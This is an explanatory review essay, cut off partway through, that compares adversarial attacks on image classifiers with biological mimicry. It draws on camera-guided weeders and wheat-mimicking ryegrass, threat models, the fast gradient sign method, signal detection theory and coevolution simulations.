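# Adversarial images and biological mimicry as threats to image classifiers in the field

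## What image classifiers do, and what adversarial images and mimicry are

A camera-guided weeder is a farm machine that photographs the ground as it crosses a field, uses a program to sort the plants in each photograph into crop and weed, and then sprays or cuts the weeds. In young wheat, those weeds can include annual ryegrass. Ryegrass and brome grass look much like wheat, and their distinguishing features take several weeks of growth to develop fully, according to *Classification of images of wheat, ryegrass and brome grass species*. Farmers want to remove them before then. If the program labels a ryegrass seedling as wheat, the weeder doesn't spray or cut it, and the plant survives to set seed.

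One such mistake slightly reduces the farmer's yield, but repeating it over many seasons could change the weed, because the ryegrass plants that look most like wheat would leave the most offspring. Guy Coleman, a weed scientist at the University of Copenhagen, raises this possibility in *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from the weed-management website GROW. Coleman argues that people weeding rice by hand drove barnyardgrass to look like rice, and that cameras will work over larger areas and more often than those people did. Coleman's thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*, provides the first experimental support, reporting a heritable shift towards wheat after two generations of selection. Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, is more hopeful about the machines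 because they do not tire and can use infrared light, which crop and weed may reflect differently even when they look the same to a person.

Either natural selection or deliberate design can produce an appearance that fools such a program. A person can alter a picture file, print a patch or paint a surface so that the program misclassifies the image, and the result may matter as much on a road or in front of a surveillance camera as in a field.

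### From pixels to a decision

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image, or an object in it, to one of a set of classes. Most current ones are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Rustom, Öğmen and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization*, used a small one called AlexNet to sort pictures of animals. AlexNet takes a picture of 227 by 227 pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, so the input is about 155,000 numbers. The first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture, multiplying and adding at each position. Each grid gives a high number wherever the patch underneath matches a certain edge or blotch of colour. Later layers do much the same to the previous layer's output, so they respond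 to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer gives 15 numbers, one for each kind of animal in the study, from bear to stick insect.

Those last numbers are the class scores. A standard final step turns scores z₁ to z_K into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The program then picks the class with the largest share. With a score of 2 for wheat and 1 for ryegrass, the shares are 73% and 27%, and the label is wheat. The shares may not be accurate probabilities, because the arithmetic does not guarantee that 73% of the plants given a 73% share for wheat are wheat. The program also cannot abstain unless someone has built in a way to do so. If the animal network is given a picture of a teapot, it will still divide its whole score among 15 animals.

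Training sets the weights. People label a large number of pictures, and a procedure repeatedly compares the network's output with the labels and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Labelling is slow. For a program that finds black-grass, a weed of cereal fields, staff at Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute, went through almost 5,000 field pictures and marked more than 12,000 black-grass plants and 10,000 other weeds by hand.

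A weeder also has to know where the plant is. A detector is a classifier that finds this by proposing boxes around parts of the picture, giving each box class scores, and discarding the boxes that score too low. *DINOv3 Meets YOLO26 for Weed Detection in Vegetable Crops* (2026) points out that an error in the position or the label can damage the crop or leave the weed standing. Some newer detectors work from a typed request instead of a fixed list of classes. *WeedExpert-R1* (2026) describes one that can search a picture for volunteer corn or sugar beet by name, and that was tested partly on species left out of the later stages of training. The features that separate two species still have to be visible in the picture, and leaves often hide the stems in photographs taken from above.

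A deployed system is a classifier at work in a product or a field operation, together with its camera, its memory of earlier frames and the action it triggers. *Assessing the Capability of YOLO- and Transformer-based Object Detectors* (2025) lists weeders including the Avo robot, which sprays herbicide, and the Robovator, which moves blades in the row between the crop plants. Somebody has to choose the score at which the nozzle opens or the blade moves. A threshold of 50% spares the plant with a 27% share for ryegrass, while a threshold of 20% kills it, along with any real wheat that scores the same. Law thinks programmers and farmers will have to decide which of the two errors they prefer.

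### Adversarial examples, and three failures that resemble them

Researchers began to study deliberate deception seriously after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a tiny change to a correctly labelled picture, typically too small for a person to notice, could make a good network label it differently. Much of the later literature treats the tiny change as essential. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader definition that includes any input an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning program err, regardless of the size of the change.

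That leaves open who decides what counts as an error. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses an "oracle", a source of true labels for the task, which for pictures is often a group of human annotators. An adversarial example is an input that someone made so that a classifier gets it wrong while a reference viewer, usually a person, gets it right. It is a physical attack if it is an object, such as a printed patch or a painted surface, that reaches the classifier through a camera.

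The reference viewer also separates adversarial examples from pictures that show nothing at all. Zhang, Chen and Qian (2023), in *Fooling Examples*, write f(x) for the classifier's label for a picture x, h(x) for a person's label and o(x) for the true one. The classifier has to choose among its k classes, while the person and the oracle may also answer "unrecognisable". The picture is an adversarial example if

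f(x) ≠ h(x) = o(x), with all three labels among the k classes,

and a fooling example if

f(x) is one of the k classes, while h(x) = o(x) = unrecognisable.

Zhang and colleagues made fooling examples by starting from random noise, or from an all-white or all-black picture, and changing it slightly until a network gave the label they had chosen. One of their pictures got the label "meerkat" with more confidence than a photograph of a meerkat did. With full access to the network, they succeeded nearly every time. When they built pictures using three networks together and tested them on a fourth, the fourth gave the chosen label, on average, to 64.8% of pictures that began as plain black and 8.2% of those that began as uniform noise. The forced choice among classes explains why such a picture gets some label, but not the confidence of that label.

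The first formula doesn't require an attacker, so it also covers an ordinary photograph of wheat that a poor network labels as ryegrass. Such errors often come from distribution shift, a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) exclude ordinary inaccuracy from the study of adversarial attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST. Such inaccuracy is common with weeds. Coleman, for example, found that detectors performed only moderately well on growth stages that were not in their training images.

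Rustom and colleagues trained one network on camouflaged animals first and clearly visible ones afterwards, and a second network in the opposite order. The network that finished on clear pictures classified 84.17% of clear test pictures and 62.07% of camouflaged ones correctly. The network that finished on camouflaged pictures scored 79.61% and 64.88%. Changing the order of training therefore moved the results by three to five points. Both networks did far worse on camouflaged pictures, even when they had trained on them most recently, which suggests that these pictures are harder as well as less familiar. The camouflage evolved to deceive eyes, and nobody designed the pictures to fool AlexNet.

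Things can also look alike by accident. Wheat and ryegrass are both grasses, and their seedlings would share narrow, upright leaves even if no farmer had ever weeded a field. Such lookalikes are a nuisance when a camera confuses them, but no attacker is involved and the resemblance did not arise through selection by the viewer. Biologists call a resemblance mimicry only if it has a history of such selection.

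### Mimicry and its three parties

Mimicry involves a model species, a mimic that resembles it, and a dupe, the viewer that the resemblance deceives. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* describes the classic form of mimicry in these terms, and Coleman applies them to the field, where wheat is the model species, ryegrass is the mimic, and the dupe can be a human eye or a camera with its program. Individuals that fool the dupe survive more often, so their looks spread without any intent on the mimic's part.

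The dupe does the selecting, so the resemblance only has to be good enough to fool the dupe. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* makes this point against the older assumption that selection always favours a perfect copy. A human observer may therefore be a poor judge of the resemblance, which is why *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish* puts the receiver's perception at the centre of any analysis. If a camera did the selecting, a weed might evolve to share with wheat whatever features the network responds to and still look like ryegrass to the farmer.

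Robertson (2013), in *Who Resembles Whom?*, examined three supposed cases of mimicry among reef fishes, using nine tests to distinguish mimicry from accidental resemblance. The false cleanerfish, a blenny that bites pieces out of other fishes' fins, passed them all. It resembles the cleaner wrasse, which picks off other fishes' parasites. The blenny's colours vary from place to place as the wrasse's do, its body is stockier than those of its close relatives, and it performs something like the wrasse's dance. The hamlets, a group of eight species, did badly, and Robertson thinks their resemblance is more likely a coincidence. Two of the tests can easily be applied to weeds too. A mimic's wheat-like features should be unusual among its near relatives and should vary from region to region along with the crop, so a photograph of one wheat-like ryegrass plant is not enough to show either pattern.

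Deceptive appearances come in several kinds, and four of them matter here.

Batesian mimicry protects a harmless species that resembles a defended one. *Detectability of a poison frog and its Batesian mimic* studies a toxic frog and a nontoxic one that birds confuse with each other. How conspicuous either frog is depends on its posture and the viewing angle, which matters for a fixed camera.

Crop mimicry, also called Vavilovian mimicry after the Russian plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, arises because weeding removes the plants that look different from the crop. The standard example is barnyardgrass in rice fields. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes some barnyardgrass as having a "rice face".

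In masquerade, an organism resembles an object that doesn't interest the viewer, such as a twig. Some caterpillars look like twigs, and their disguise does not depend on a matching background. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* (Rubin and Kawahara, 2023) describes an experiment in which chicks encountered these caterpillars on a blank background. Chicks that had met twigs before approached the caterpillars more slowly than chicks that had not.

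Camouflage by background matching depends on the animal's surroundings. The Indochinese box turtle has yellow stripes on a dark shell, and the stripes blend into the leaves when the turtle half-buries itself in leaf litter.

The last of these works against detection, because the viewer never separates the animal from its surroundings. The other three work against recognition, because the viewer finds the animal or plant but mistakes it for something else. *Finding a signal hidden among noise* distinguishes hiding from masquerade in this way, and Huang and Caro (2023), in *Outstanding issues in the study of antipredator defenses*, use the same distinction to sort a long table of defences. The distinction is not always clear. The same box turtle, fully exposed on open ground, seems to pass for a few fallen leaves, which is masquerade. Huang and Caro list disruptive markings, which break up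 an animal's outline, under detection in their table and under identification in their text. Some beetles cover themselves in debris, and *Passive debris cloaking in beetles provides non-visual camouflage against predatory ants* found that the covering made ants less likely to notice the beetles and less likely to attack after noticing them.

If detection fails, a detector draws no box around the object, and if recognition fails, it draws a box with the wrong label. A weeder that fires only at boxes labelled "weed" spares the weed in both cases, so a surviving weed alone is not enough to identify which failure occurred.

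### Threat models

Unlike a weed, an attacker has a purpose, and a claim that an attack works means little without a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which security researchers call a threat model. Gilmer and colleagues first divide attacks by goal into targeted ones, which need one particular wrong label, and untargeted ones, which succeed with any wrong label. They add that if the attacker could achieve the same end more easily without causing a labelling error, a study of the attack may miss what matters for that system's security.

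Under the strictest limits, an attacker is given a picture and may alter it only in ways that no person could detect. Under the loosest, the attacker may use any image. Most real cases that Gilmer and colleagues could think of fall in between. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past a program that matches videos, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers want the stream to succeed and will accept such changes as long as the match stays watchable. A person in disguise can take on anyone's face, provided that nobody notices the mask.

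In the white-box case, the attacker can see the inside of the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker has no such view but may be able to submit pictures and see the labels, perhaps only a limited number of times. An attacker who cannot do even that can build the attack on another classifier and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on a classifier it was not built on. The 8.2% and 64.8% for fooling pictures are transfer rates. *SoK* (2024), a study of what attackers know, uses finer categories, with separate entries for knowledge of the data and of the test that decides whether a change stays within the permitted limits.

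It also matters whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues regard as a significant advantage. Most work on defences assumes that the defender moves first, with a fixed classifier that must withstand any attack that follows.

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of trials in which it has the intended effect. A trial may be one picture, one frame of video or one drive past a road sign, and the same sticker can have very different success rates depending on which is used.

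### A ladder of evidence

Tests of deception differ in how much of the world they include. There are roughly four rungs:

1. One image. A researcher feeds a file to a classifier and reads the label.
2. One object before a camera. Someone prints the patch or pots the plant and photographs it, so that distance, angle and light play a part.
3. A whole product. The classifier runs inside a deployed system, and the test counts what the system does: whether the car stops or the nozzle opens.
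4. An event in the world. A deception happens outside any test, and someone records it.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of single components rather than whole systems. *SoK* (2022), a survey of 63 works on attacks and defences in automated driving, found that 90.5% tested a single component, such as the detector, and only 25.4% examined the vehicle's behaviour (some did both). *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that every earlier study of attacks that hide objects from a car's detector had counted missed objects frame by frame, and that none had tested the system around the detector.

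The gap is serious because the same success rate against a detector can lead to different behaviour by the car. If a stop sign is in view for five seconds, at ten frames a second, and a sticker hides it from the detector in 90% of the frames, the detector still finds the sign in about five of the 50 frames. One car might brake in response, while another, whose software requires several detections in a row, might drive through. Research on whole systems has grown quickly since, according to *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), though much of it takes place in simulation and so falls short of the third rung.

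Evidence from a higher rung is closer to what a driver or a farmer cares about, but it often makes the cause harder to identify. If ryegrass is still standing in a sprayed field at harvest, the camera may have labelled it wheat, or the herbicide may have failed. Evidence from the bottom rung, such as a photograph of the seedling and the label it received, would help show which happened.

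## Theory: how far mimicry and adversarial attack are the same problem

Computer scientists usually describe deception from the attacker's side, asking which change to a picture will do the most damage against a given classifier. Biologists tend to start with the animal being deceived, asking how a predator should treat an insect that may or may not sting. Both descriptions apply to a weed in front of a camera. The weed's appearance corresponds to the altered picture, and whoever sets the sprayer has to weigh two kinds of mistake, as the predator does.

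### The attacker's problem

Let x be a picture, y its true label and δ a change, meaning a list of amounts to add to the numbers that make up the picture. A loss L measures how badly the classifier does. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the share that the classifier gives to the true label, which is zero when that share is 100% and grows without limit as the share falls towards zero. The attacker's problem is then to

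maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ in S,

where S is the permitted set. In the case that researchers have studied most, S holds every change that moves no single number by more than a small amount ε. For a printed patch, S allows any change inside a small region and none outside it. In a targeted attack, with t as the chosen wrong label, the attacker minimises L(x + δ, t) instead.

Rustom and colleagues describe animal disguises in similar terms, as movements in the space of features that a viewer extracts from a scene. Mimicry resembles a targeted attack because it moves the animal into the region of some other object.

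A linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why very small changes can be enough. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that the sum is the score for wheat minus the score for ryegrass, and that the weights, some positive and some negative, average 0.01 in size. The attacker shifts every number by 0.01, about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. Every one of these shifts lowers the sum, and together they lower it by

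150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15.

A picture that started one point in favour of wheat, with a share of 73%, ends 14 points against it, with a share below one in a million. The attack is this strong because the attacker knows which direction to make each shift. If a coin toss chose each direction instead, and every weight were exactly 0.01 in size, the shifts would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.04.

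Rademaker, Bengio and François (2018), in *Attack and defence in cellular decision-making*, credit this explanation to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who called it the linearity hypothesis. A neural network isn't linear, but close to any one picture it may behave almost as if it were. The attacker calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises with each input, and uses only its signs:

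δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x).

This is the fast gradient sign method. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recalculate the gradient after each, and trim the total change back into S. A black-box attacker has to estimate the direction or compute it on another network, and a physical attack must also still work when a camera captures it.

### Why a network would rely on such faint details

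The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training would produce a network that depends on thousands of faint details. Rademaker and colleagues retell an example from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues that suggests an answer.

Suppose every picture has a label of +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. In the average of all 10,000, however, the noise shrinks to a standard deviation of 0.01, and the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. A network trained for accuracy should therefore use the average and ignore the strong feature. An attacker can then shift each weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is much smaller than the noise. This moves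 the average from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the network is wrong 99.9% of the time, although the strong feature has not changed.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues generalized this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). A feature g turns a picture x into a number. They call it useful if y × g(x) is positive on average, which means the feature tends to agree with the label y. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after the worst change in S. They argue that many adversarial examples exploit features that are useful but not robustly useful. These features predict the class, but people don't notice them.

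Their main experiment used small photographs in ten classes, such as ships and dogs. They altered each photograph slightly until a network gave it a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class, so the collection looked badly labelled to a person. In the harder version, the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so a network relying on the visible contents of the pictures would consistently learn the wrong labels. A new network trained only on this collection still classified about 44% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Only the faint alterations connected the training pictures to the right labels, so the alterations must have carried information that also holds for ordinary photographs.

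In a reply titled *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the altered pictures learned nothing about ordinary ones. At least some attacks, then, exploit no predictive feature. Eric Wallace, also in reply, showed that a network could learn a fair amount from unaltered pictures carrying another network's mistaken labels. This makes the relabelling experiment harder to interpret, because a network's errors may pass on much of what it has learned. Ang Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that the non-robust features were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They concluded that these features are closer to shortcuts of one style of training than to general properties of the objects. Together,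 these results support the narrower claim that some attacks use patterns that predict the class, at least for networks trained in the usual way, and others use quirks of a single network.

The difference would affect how long a weed's mimicry lasts. If the network relies on a real regularity in photographs of wheat that a farmer overlooks, ryegrass could evolve the same regularity and still benefit after the manufacturer retrains the network or the farmer buys another brand. A resemblance that exploits only one network's quirks would probably stop working at the next software update.

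People, too, can rely on a cue that predicts imperfectly. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity* (2019), Kikuchi, Dornhaus and colleagues had students hunt virtual prey. Shape always indicated correctly whether the prey was good to eat, while colour was right 78% of the time (for some students the roles were swapped). With only two shapes to learn, the students went almost entirely by shape. With eight, they relied more on colour, even though they made more mistakes that way. A mimic that copied only the colour would then have done well. But the students could see both cues clearly, so the experiment shows a preference for an easy rule, not sensitivity to details that other viewers miss.

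### The dupe's problem

Smyth, Pearce and Oaten (1975), in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, brought to mimicry a theory of how to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose that a predator meets an insect and perceives some cue x, such as how wasp-like its stripes are. A share p of such insects are harmless mimics and the rest belong to the defended model species. Eating a mimic gains the predator b, attacking a defended insect costs it c, and leaving either alone gains nothing. An attack pays on average if

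p × P(x | mimic) × b > (1 − p) × P(x | model species) × c,

and rearranging gives the rule

P(x | mimic) / P(x | model species) > (1 − p)c / (pb).

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often mimics produce this cue than the model species does. The right side doesn't depend on the cue. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general version in which each of the four combinations of situation and action can have its own value.

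Suppose the cue is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both species, and has a mean of 0 for the model species and 2 for the mimics, so a higher value means a less wasp-like insect. The likelihood ratio is then exp(2x − 2), and the predator should attack whenever x exceeds 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)c / (pb)].

| Share of mimics (p) | Cost of a mistake (c) | Attack if cue exceeds | Mimics attacked | Defended insects attacked |
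|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal to b | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 50% | 10 times b | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 10% | equal to b | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 10 times b | 3.25 | 11% | 0.06% |

The predator sees equally well in all four rows. In the second row, it leaves more than half the mimics alone because stings do it a lot of harm. In the third, it leaves nearly as many alone because mimics are rare.

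The same reasoning offers one explanation for why so many mimics are poor copies. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, found that, beyond a certain level of resemblance, selection does little or nothing to improve the copy if attacking the model species does the predator serious harm or if the mimic is scarce. In the example, with c at ten times b and equal numbers of each species, lowering the mimics' average from 2 to 1 cuts the share attacked from 44% to under 4%, once the predator has adjusted its threshold, so further improvement can save only a few more. With c equal to b, the same change still leaves 69% attacked, so a better copy could protect many more.

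Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the prediction on 30 people who sorted patterns of blue and yellow pixels. Participants who attacked the model pattern received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration. Less accurate mimics escaped attack when the penalty was a shock. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, reviewed 11 explanations for imperfect mimicry and judged this one, relaxed selection, the best supported. They noted, however, that biologists had thoroughly examined only a few groups of species, some of them in tests on birds.

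### The same threshold in a weeder

For a weeder, let b be the value of removing a weed and c the loss from destroying a wheat plant. Spraying pays under the rule already given, with weeds in place of mimics and wheat in place of the defended species. It is easier to state the rule in terms of the share q that the program gives to "weed". If those shares were accurate probabilities, the machine should spray when

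q > c / (b + c).

If losing a wheat plant and missing a weed are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a weed is four times as bad, it is 20%. If losing a wheat plant is ten times as bad, it is 91%, and with the cues in the table the machine sprays 44% of the weeds and 1.6% of the wheat. A heavy penalty for spraying the crop therefore protects weeds that are rather poor mimics of wheat, much as a wasp's sting protects rather poor mimics of wasps. The penalty may also weaken selection for better mimicry. More weeds would then survive under a high threshold, but they would not necessarily evolve to resemble wheat faster.

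The rule treats each decision in isolation, and Trimmer and colleagues show that this can reverse its predictions. Under the standard rule, an animal choosing between foraging and fleeing from a possible predator should flee more readily where predators are common. In their calculations, the animal uses one unit of food at each step, gains two if it forages, and needs ten to reproduce. Fleeing leaves it hungrier and facing the same danger at the next step, so it does best to flee less readily where predators are common. This holds only if the danger persists, since an animal that expects the danger to pass soon does better to wait for that.

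A weeder also makes repeated decisions. Any ryegrass plant it leaves this year will drop seed that it has to deal with next year, so a farmer who counts only this season's yield sets b too low and the threshold too high.

Signal detection theory also takes the overlap between the two bell curves as given, although a viewer could often reduce it by looking more carefully. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, weigh the resources perception requires against the harm of confusing one thing with another. An animal has to tell tigers from bushes, but it can save effort by treating tigers and lions alike. If it can tolerate an average harm from errors greater than that of the least harmful confusion, the perceptual resources it needs level off as the number of kinds of thing around it grows. If it can't, they keep growing with the logarithm of that number. Evolved eyes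 should therefore be worst at distinctions that have rarely mattered, which mimics can exploit. Classifier training usually penalises all confusions equally unless a programmer weights them, so a network may be no better at telling ryegrass from wheat than at telling two weeds apart, even though only the first distinction affects what the machine does.

### Where the two problems meet: immune cells

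Rademaker and colleagues applied the mathematics of adversarial attacks directly to a biological dupe, the T cell. This immune cell has to distinguish foreign molecules from the body's own. Both kinds act as ligands, which bind to receptors on the cell's surface, and foreign ones generally stay bound longer. The cell should respond to even a few ligands whose binding time τ is above some threshold and ignore any number below it. But it cannot time each binding separately and has to work with totals over all its receptors. Some ligands that trigger no response themselves can suppress the response to foreign ones, an effect called antagonism.

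The cell's response in their equations is

T = Σ kτᴺ / Σ kτᵐ,

where k is the rate at which a ligand binds, the sums run over all the receptors, and N and m describe the cell's internal chemistry. The simplest version has N = 1 and m = 0, which makes T the average binding time. The researchers treated k and τ at each receptor as if they were pixels and applied the fast gradient sign method. The worst small change turned out to be a slight shortening of every binding time, together with a ligand on every empty receptor that binds rarely and briefly. Biologists already knew antagonism of this sort, by large numbers of weakly bound ligands.

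A T cell has roughly 30,000 receptors. Suppose that 100 foreign ligands each have k = 1 and τ = 1, that 30,000 receptors are empty, and that ε is 0.01. The response starts at 1 and falls to

(100 × 0.99 + 30,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) / (100 + 30,000 × 0.01) = 102 / 400 ≈ 0.26.

Changes of one hundredth have cut the response by three quarters, for the same reason that small changes to an image's 150,528 pixel values can change the label a classifier gives it.

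Larger values of N and m make the cell much harder to fool in this way, because raising a very short binding time to a power makes it negligible. With N = 4 and m = 2, the values that best match the experiments on T cells, the same change lowers the response by only 2%. Antagonism is still possible, but only from ligands that bind for nearly as long as foreign ones. If these ligands bind three times as often in total as the foreign ones, the most damaging have a binding time of about 0.58 and cut the response by a third.

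Rademaker and colleagues found a similar change in a small network that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They copied the cell's method by passing every pixel through a function that turns faint greys almost black, so that a brightness of 0.2 becomes about 0.01. This filtered out the gradient-sign attack. An attacker could still succeed by switching a few well-chosen pixels fully on or off, but the resulting digits were often ambiguous to people too.

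So there are at least two kinds of attack, one that makes tiny changes to many inputs and one that makes large changes to a few. A dupe that discounts faint evidence blocks the first kind but not the second, in which the deceiver has to look something like what it imitates. This makes the remaining kind of adversarial attack much more like mimicry. However, the match is between equations, and the network was very small and separated only two classes, so the result is weak evidence of how a classifier would handle photographs of seedlings.

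Theories of mimicry have also been used in immunology. *Molecular crypsis by pathogenic fungi using human factor H. A numerical model* bases its model of how the immune system decides whether to attack a cell on earlier work on mimicry. The decision threshold balances attacks on the body's own cells against missed fungi, with each error weighted by how often the immune system meets that kind of cell.

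### Natural selection as a black-box search

In a wheat field, selection by a weeder is a black-box search without gradients. It provides even less feedback than a human attacker usually gets, because the only result of each trial is whether the plant lived. Even that result is noisy, since herbicide sometimes fails.

Such a search can still find the right direction. In the second row of the table, 56% of mimics escape, while a variant whose average lies 0.1 closer to the model species escapes 60% of the time. This difference is too small to detect from one plant's survival, but over many plants the variant leaves more offspring. This works only because the cue varies. If every ryegrass plant presented exactly the same cue from every angle and in every light, a plant that came only part of the way to the threshold would gain nothing. How quickly the average moves also depends on how much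 of the variation is heritable, as described by the breeder's equation.

Engineers use the same principle in genetic algorithms, which keep, recombine and mutate the better candidates. Some have used these algorithms to make adversarial images. *Coevolution of Camouflage* (Reynolds, 2023) describes a simulation in which both prey and predators can change. The prey are 400 flat disks, each with a coloured texture produced by a small program. The predators are 40 neural networks with 3.2 million weights each. At every step, the simulation places three prey on a random piece of a background photograph, such as gravel or fallen leaves, and three predators each guess where the most conspicuous one is. If the best guess lands on a disk, that prey dies and the simulation replaces it with a mutated offspring of the other two. If all three predators miss, all the prey survive.

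The predators also face selection. A predator may starve if it aims worst, misses every disk and has succeeded in fewer than 40% of its last 20 hunts. A mutated copy of a survivor then takes its place. Each predator also keeps training during its life on up to 500 pictures from its own hunts. The prey get no information about the networks' weights, their scores or how near a miss was.

A typical run lasts 12,000 steps, so predators can replace the prey population at most 30 times. On easy backgrounds such as oak litter, nearly every run produced effective camouflage. On hard ones, such as yellow flowers with large plain areas of yellow and green, perhaps a third to a half did. Reynolds tracked progress with a fixed network that had been trained to find conspicuous disks but never trained on the evolving prey. In two runs that differed only in their random starting point, the prey's ability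 to hide from this network rose quickly for about 5,000 steps and slowly after that. The two runs followed similar curves but produced different patterns on the disks.

This is good evidence that selection through survival alone can produce appearances that neural networks fail to find. It is weaker evidence about who would win the contest, because the fixed network used to measure how well the prey hide doesn't learn. Reynolds also chose most of the published pictures by hand and describes the work as an existence proof.

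The best prey could also briefly fool a person, so they weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. This may be because the prey faced a population of networks that kept retraining, which would make it hard to exploit the quirks of any one network, but the textures that the programs tend to produce could also explain it. The prey hid rather than coming to resemble some other object, so the simulation concerns failures of detection and leaves open whether the same process would produce a mimic of a wheat plant.

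### How far the parallel holds

A classifier gives the same image the same label whether an attacker designed it or natural selection produced it. But the two processes search for deceptive appearances differently. An attacker can test designs on a copy of the network, accept a few useless intermediate versions, and plan for a defence that nobody has installed yet. Natural selection cannot plan ahead, and each stage generally has to survive about as well as the one before. Selection also favours any trait that improves survival, whether or not it deceives the classifier. A weed can escape by emerging after the machine has passed or by tolerating the herbicide.

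The permitted changes differ even more. An attacker with a picture file can set each of its 150,528 numbers separately, but ryegrass can change only heritable traits such as leaf width, colour and angle of growth, each of which alters many pixels together. This removes most of the advantage of making thousands of tiny, coordinated shifts and pushes the weed towards large changes in a few traits. A weed that fools a classifier should therefore look at least somewhat like the crop, although the classifier may give some traits far more weight than a farmer would. A person with a paintbrush is in between, because they can choose any pattern but can't control individual pixels in the photograph.

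A digital attacker can usually make any change within the permitted set without penalty, but each change to an organism's appearance may reduce its survival or reproduction in other ways. For example, Chittka and Osorio (2007) mention in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry* that an insect's colours also affect its temperature. If a narrower leaf raised a weed's chance of survival from 50% to 60% but cut its seed by a fifth, the average plant would leave fewer seeds than before, because 0.6 × 0.8 is 0.48, which is less than 0.5. Selection may therefore stop well short of the most deceptive appearance.

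Mimics also lose protection as they become common, because p rises and attacks become more worthwhile. Classical theory therefore predicts that mimics will live alongside their model species, although *Eco-evolutionary metapopulation dynamics of Batesian mimicry* (2025) notes several reports of mimics living elsewhere. An installed classifier doesn't automatically respond to how common mimics are. If its makers train it on equal numbers of weeds and wheat and never correct for the proportions in the field, its threshold stays the same whether weeds make up a tenth of the plants or half. A wheat-like weed can then spread without losing its protection, until somebody notices and changes the classifier. Crop rotation still limits the weed, since resembling wheat gives it little protection in a field of beans.

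The model species may also respond. Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt (2009), in *Warning Signals Evolve to Disengage Batesian Mimics*, examine the idea that defended prey became conspicuous so that predators would not confuse them with edible prey. Kikuchi and Pfennig expect the mimic to usually prevail, because it gains from every improvement, while a defended animal that looks unusual loses the protection of the familiar signal. With wheat, by contrast, breeders could introduce a distinctive appearance across whole fields at once, because farmers who buy their seed sow what breeders have chosen.

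The largest difference may be in how the deceived animal or network learns. Lynn (2005) points out that an inexperienced animal can see the difference between two kinds of prey and still not know which to attack. Experience can also make a predator easier to fool. Chittka and Osorio suggest that a bird stung by two species of bumblebee might learn to avoid everything shaped like them, including harmless flies. An installed network usually stays the same until its makers retrain it, so a weed population can adapt to the same network for as many seasons as that takes.

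Once the makers act, they have the advantage that Gilmer and colleagues describe for a defender who moves second, because the weeds cannot change in appearance before the next generation and anyone can photograph them in the meantime. But the new photographs need labels, and retraining will help only if the people labeling them can still tell the weed from the wheat.

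## Experiments on animals and people as the deceived viewers

People can keep telling a weed from wheat only while the two differ enough for an experienced viewer to learn to use the difference. Living mimics are poorly suited to measuring this limit because they show only the degrees of resemblance that happened to evolve. In *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*, Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) instead presented predators with artificial insects that do not exist in nature.

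### Printed flies and wasps

The team photographed dead flies and wasps from 36 angles each and turned the photos into coloured 3D shapes. They then used software to compute forms between a fly and the common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size, and 3D-printed them in plastic. A 75% wasp is three quarters of the way from the fly to the wasp. Hoverflies are a family of harmless flies that often have wasp-like stripes, but to people, the best of the printed copies look much more like the wasp than any living hoverfly does.

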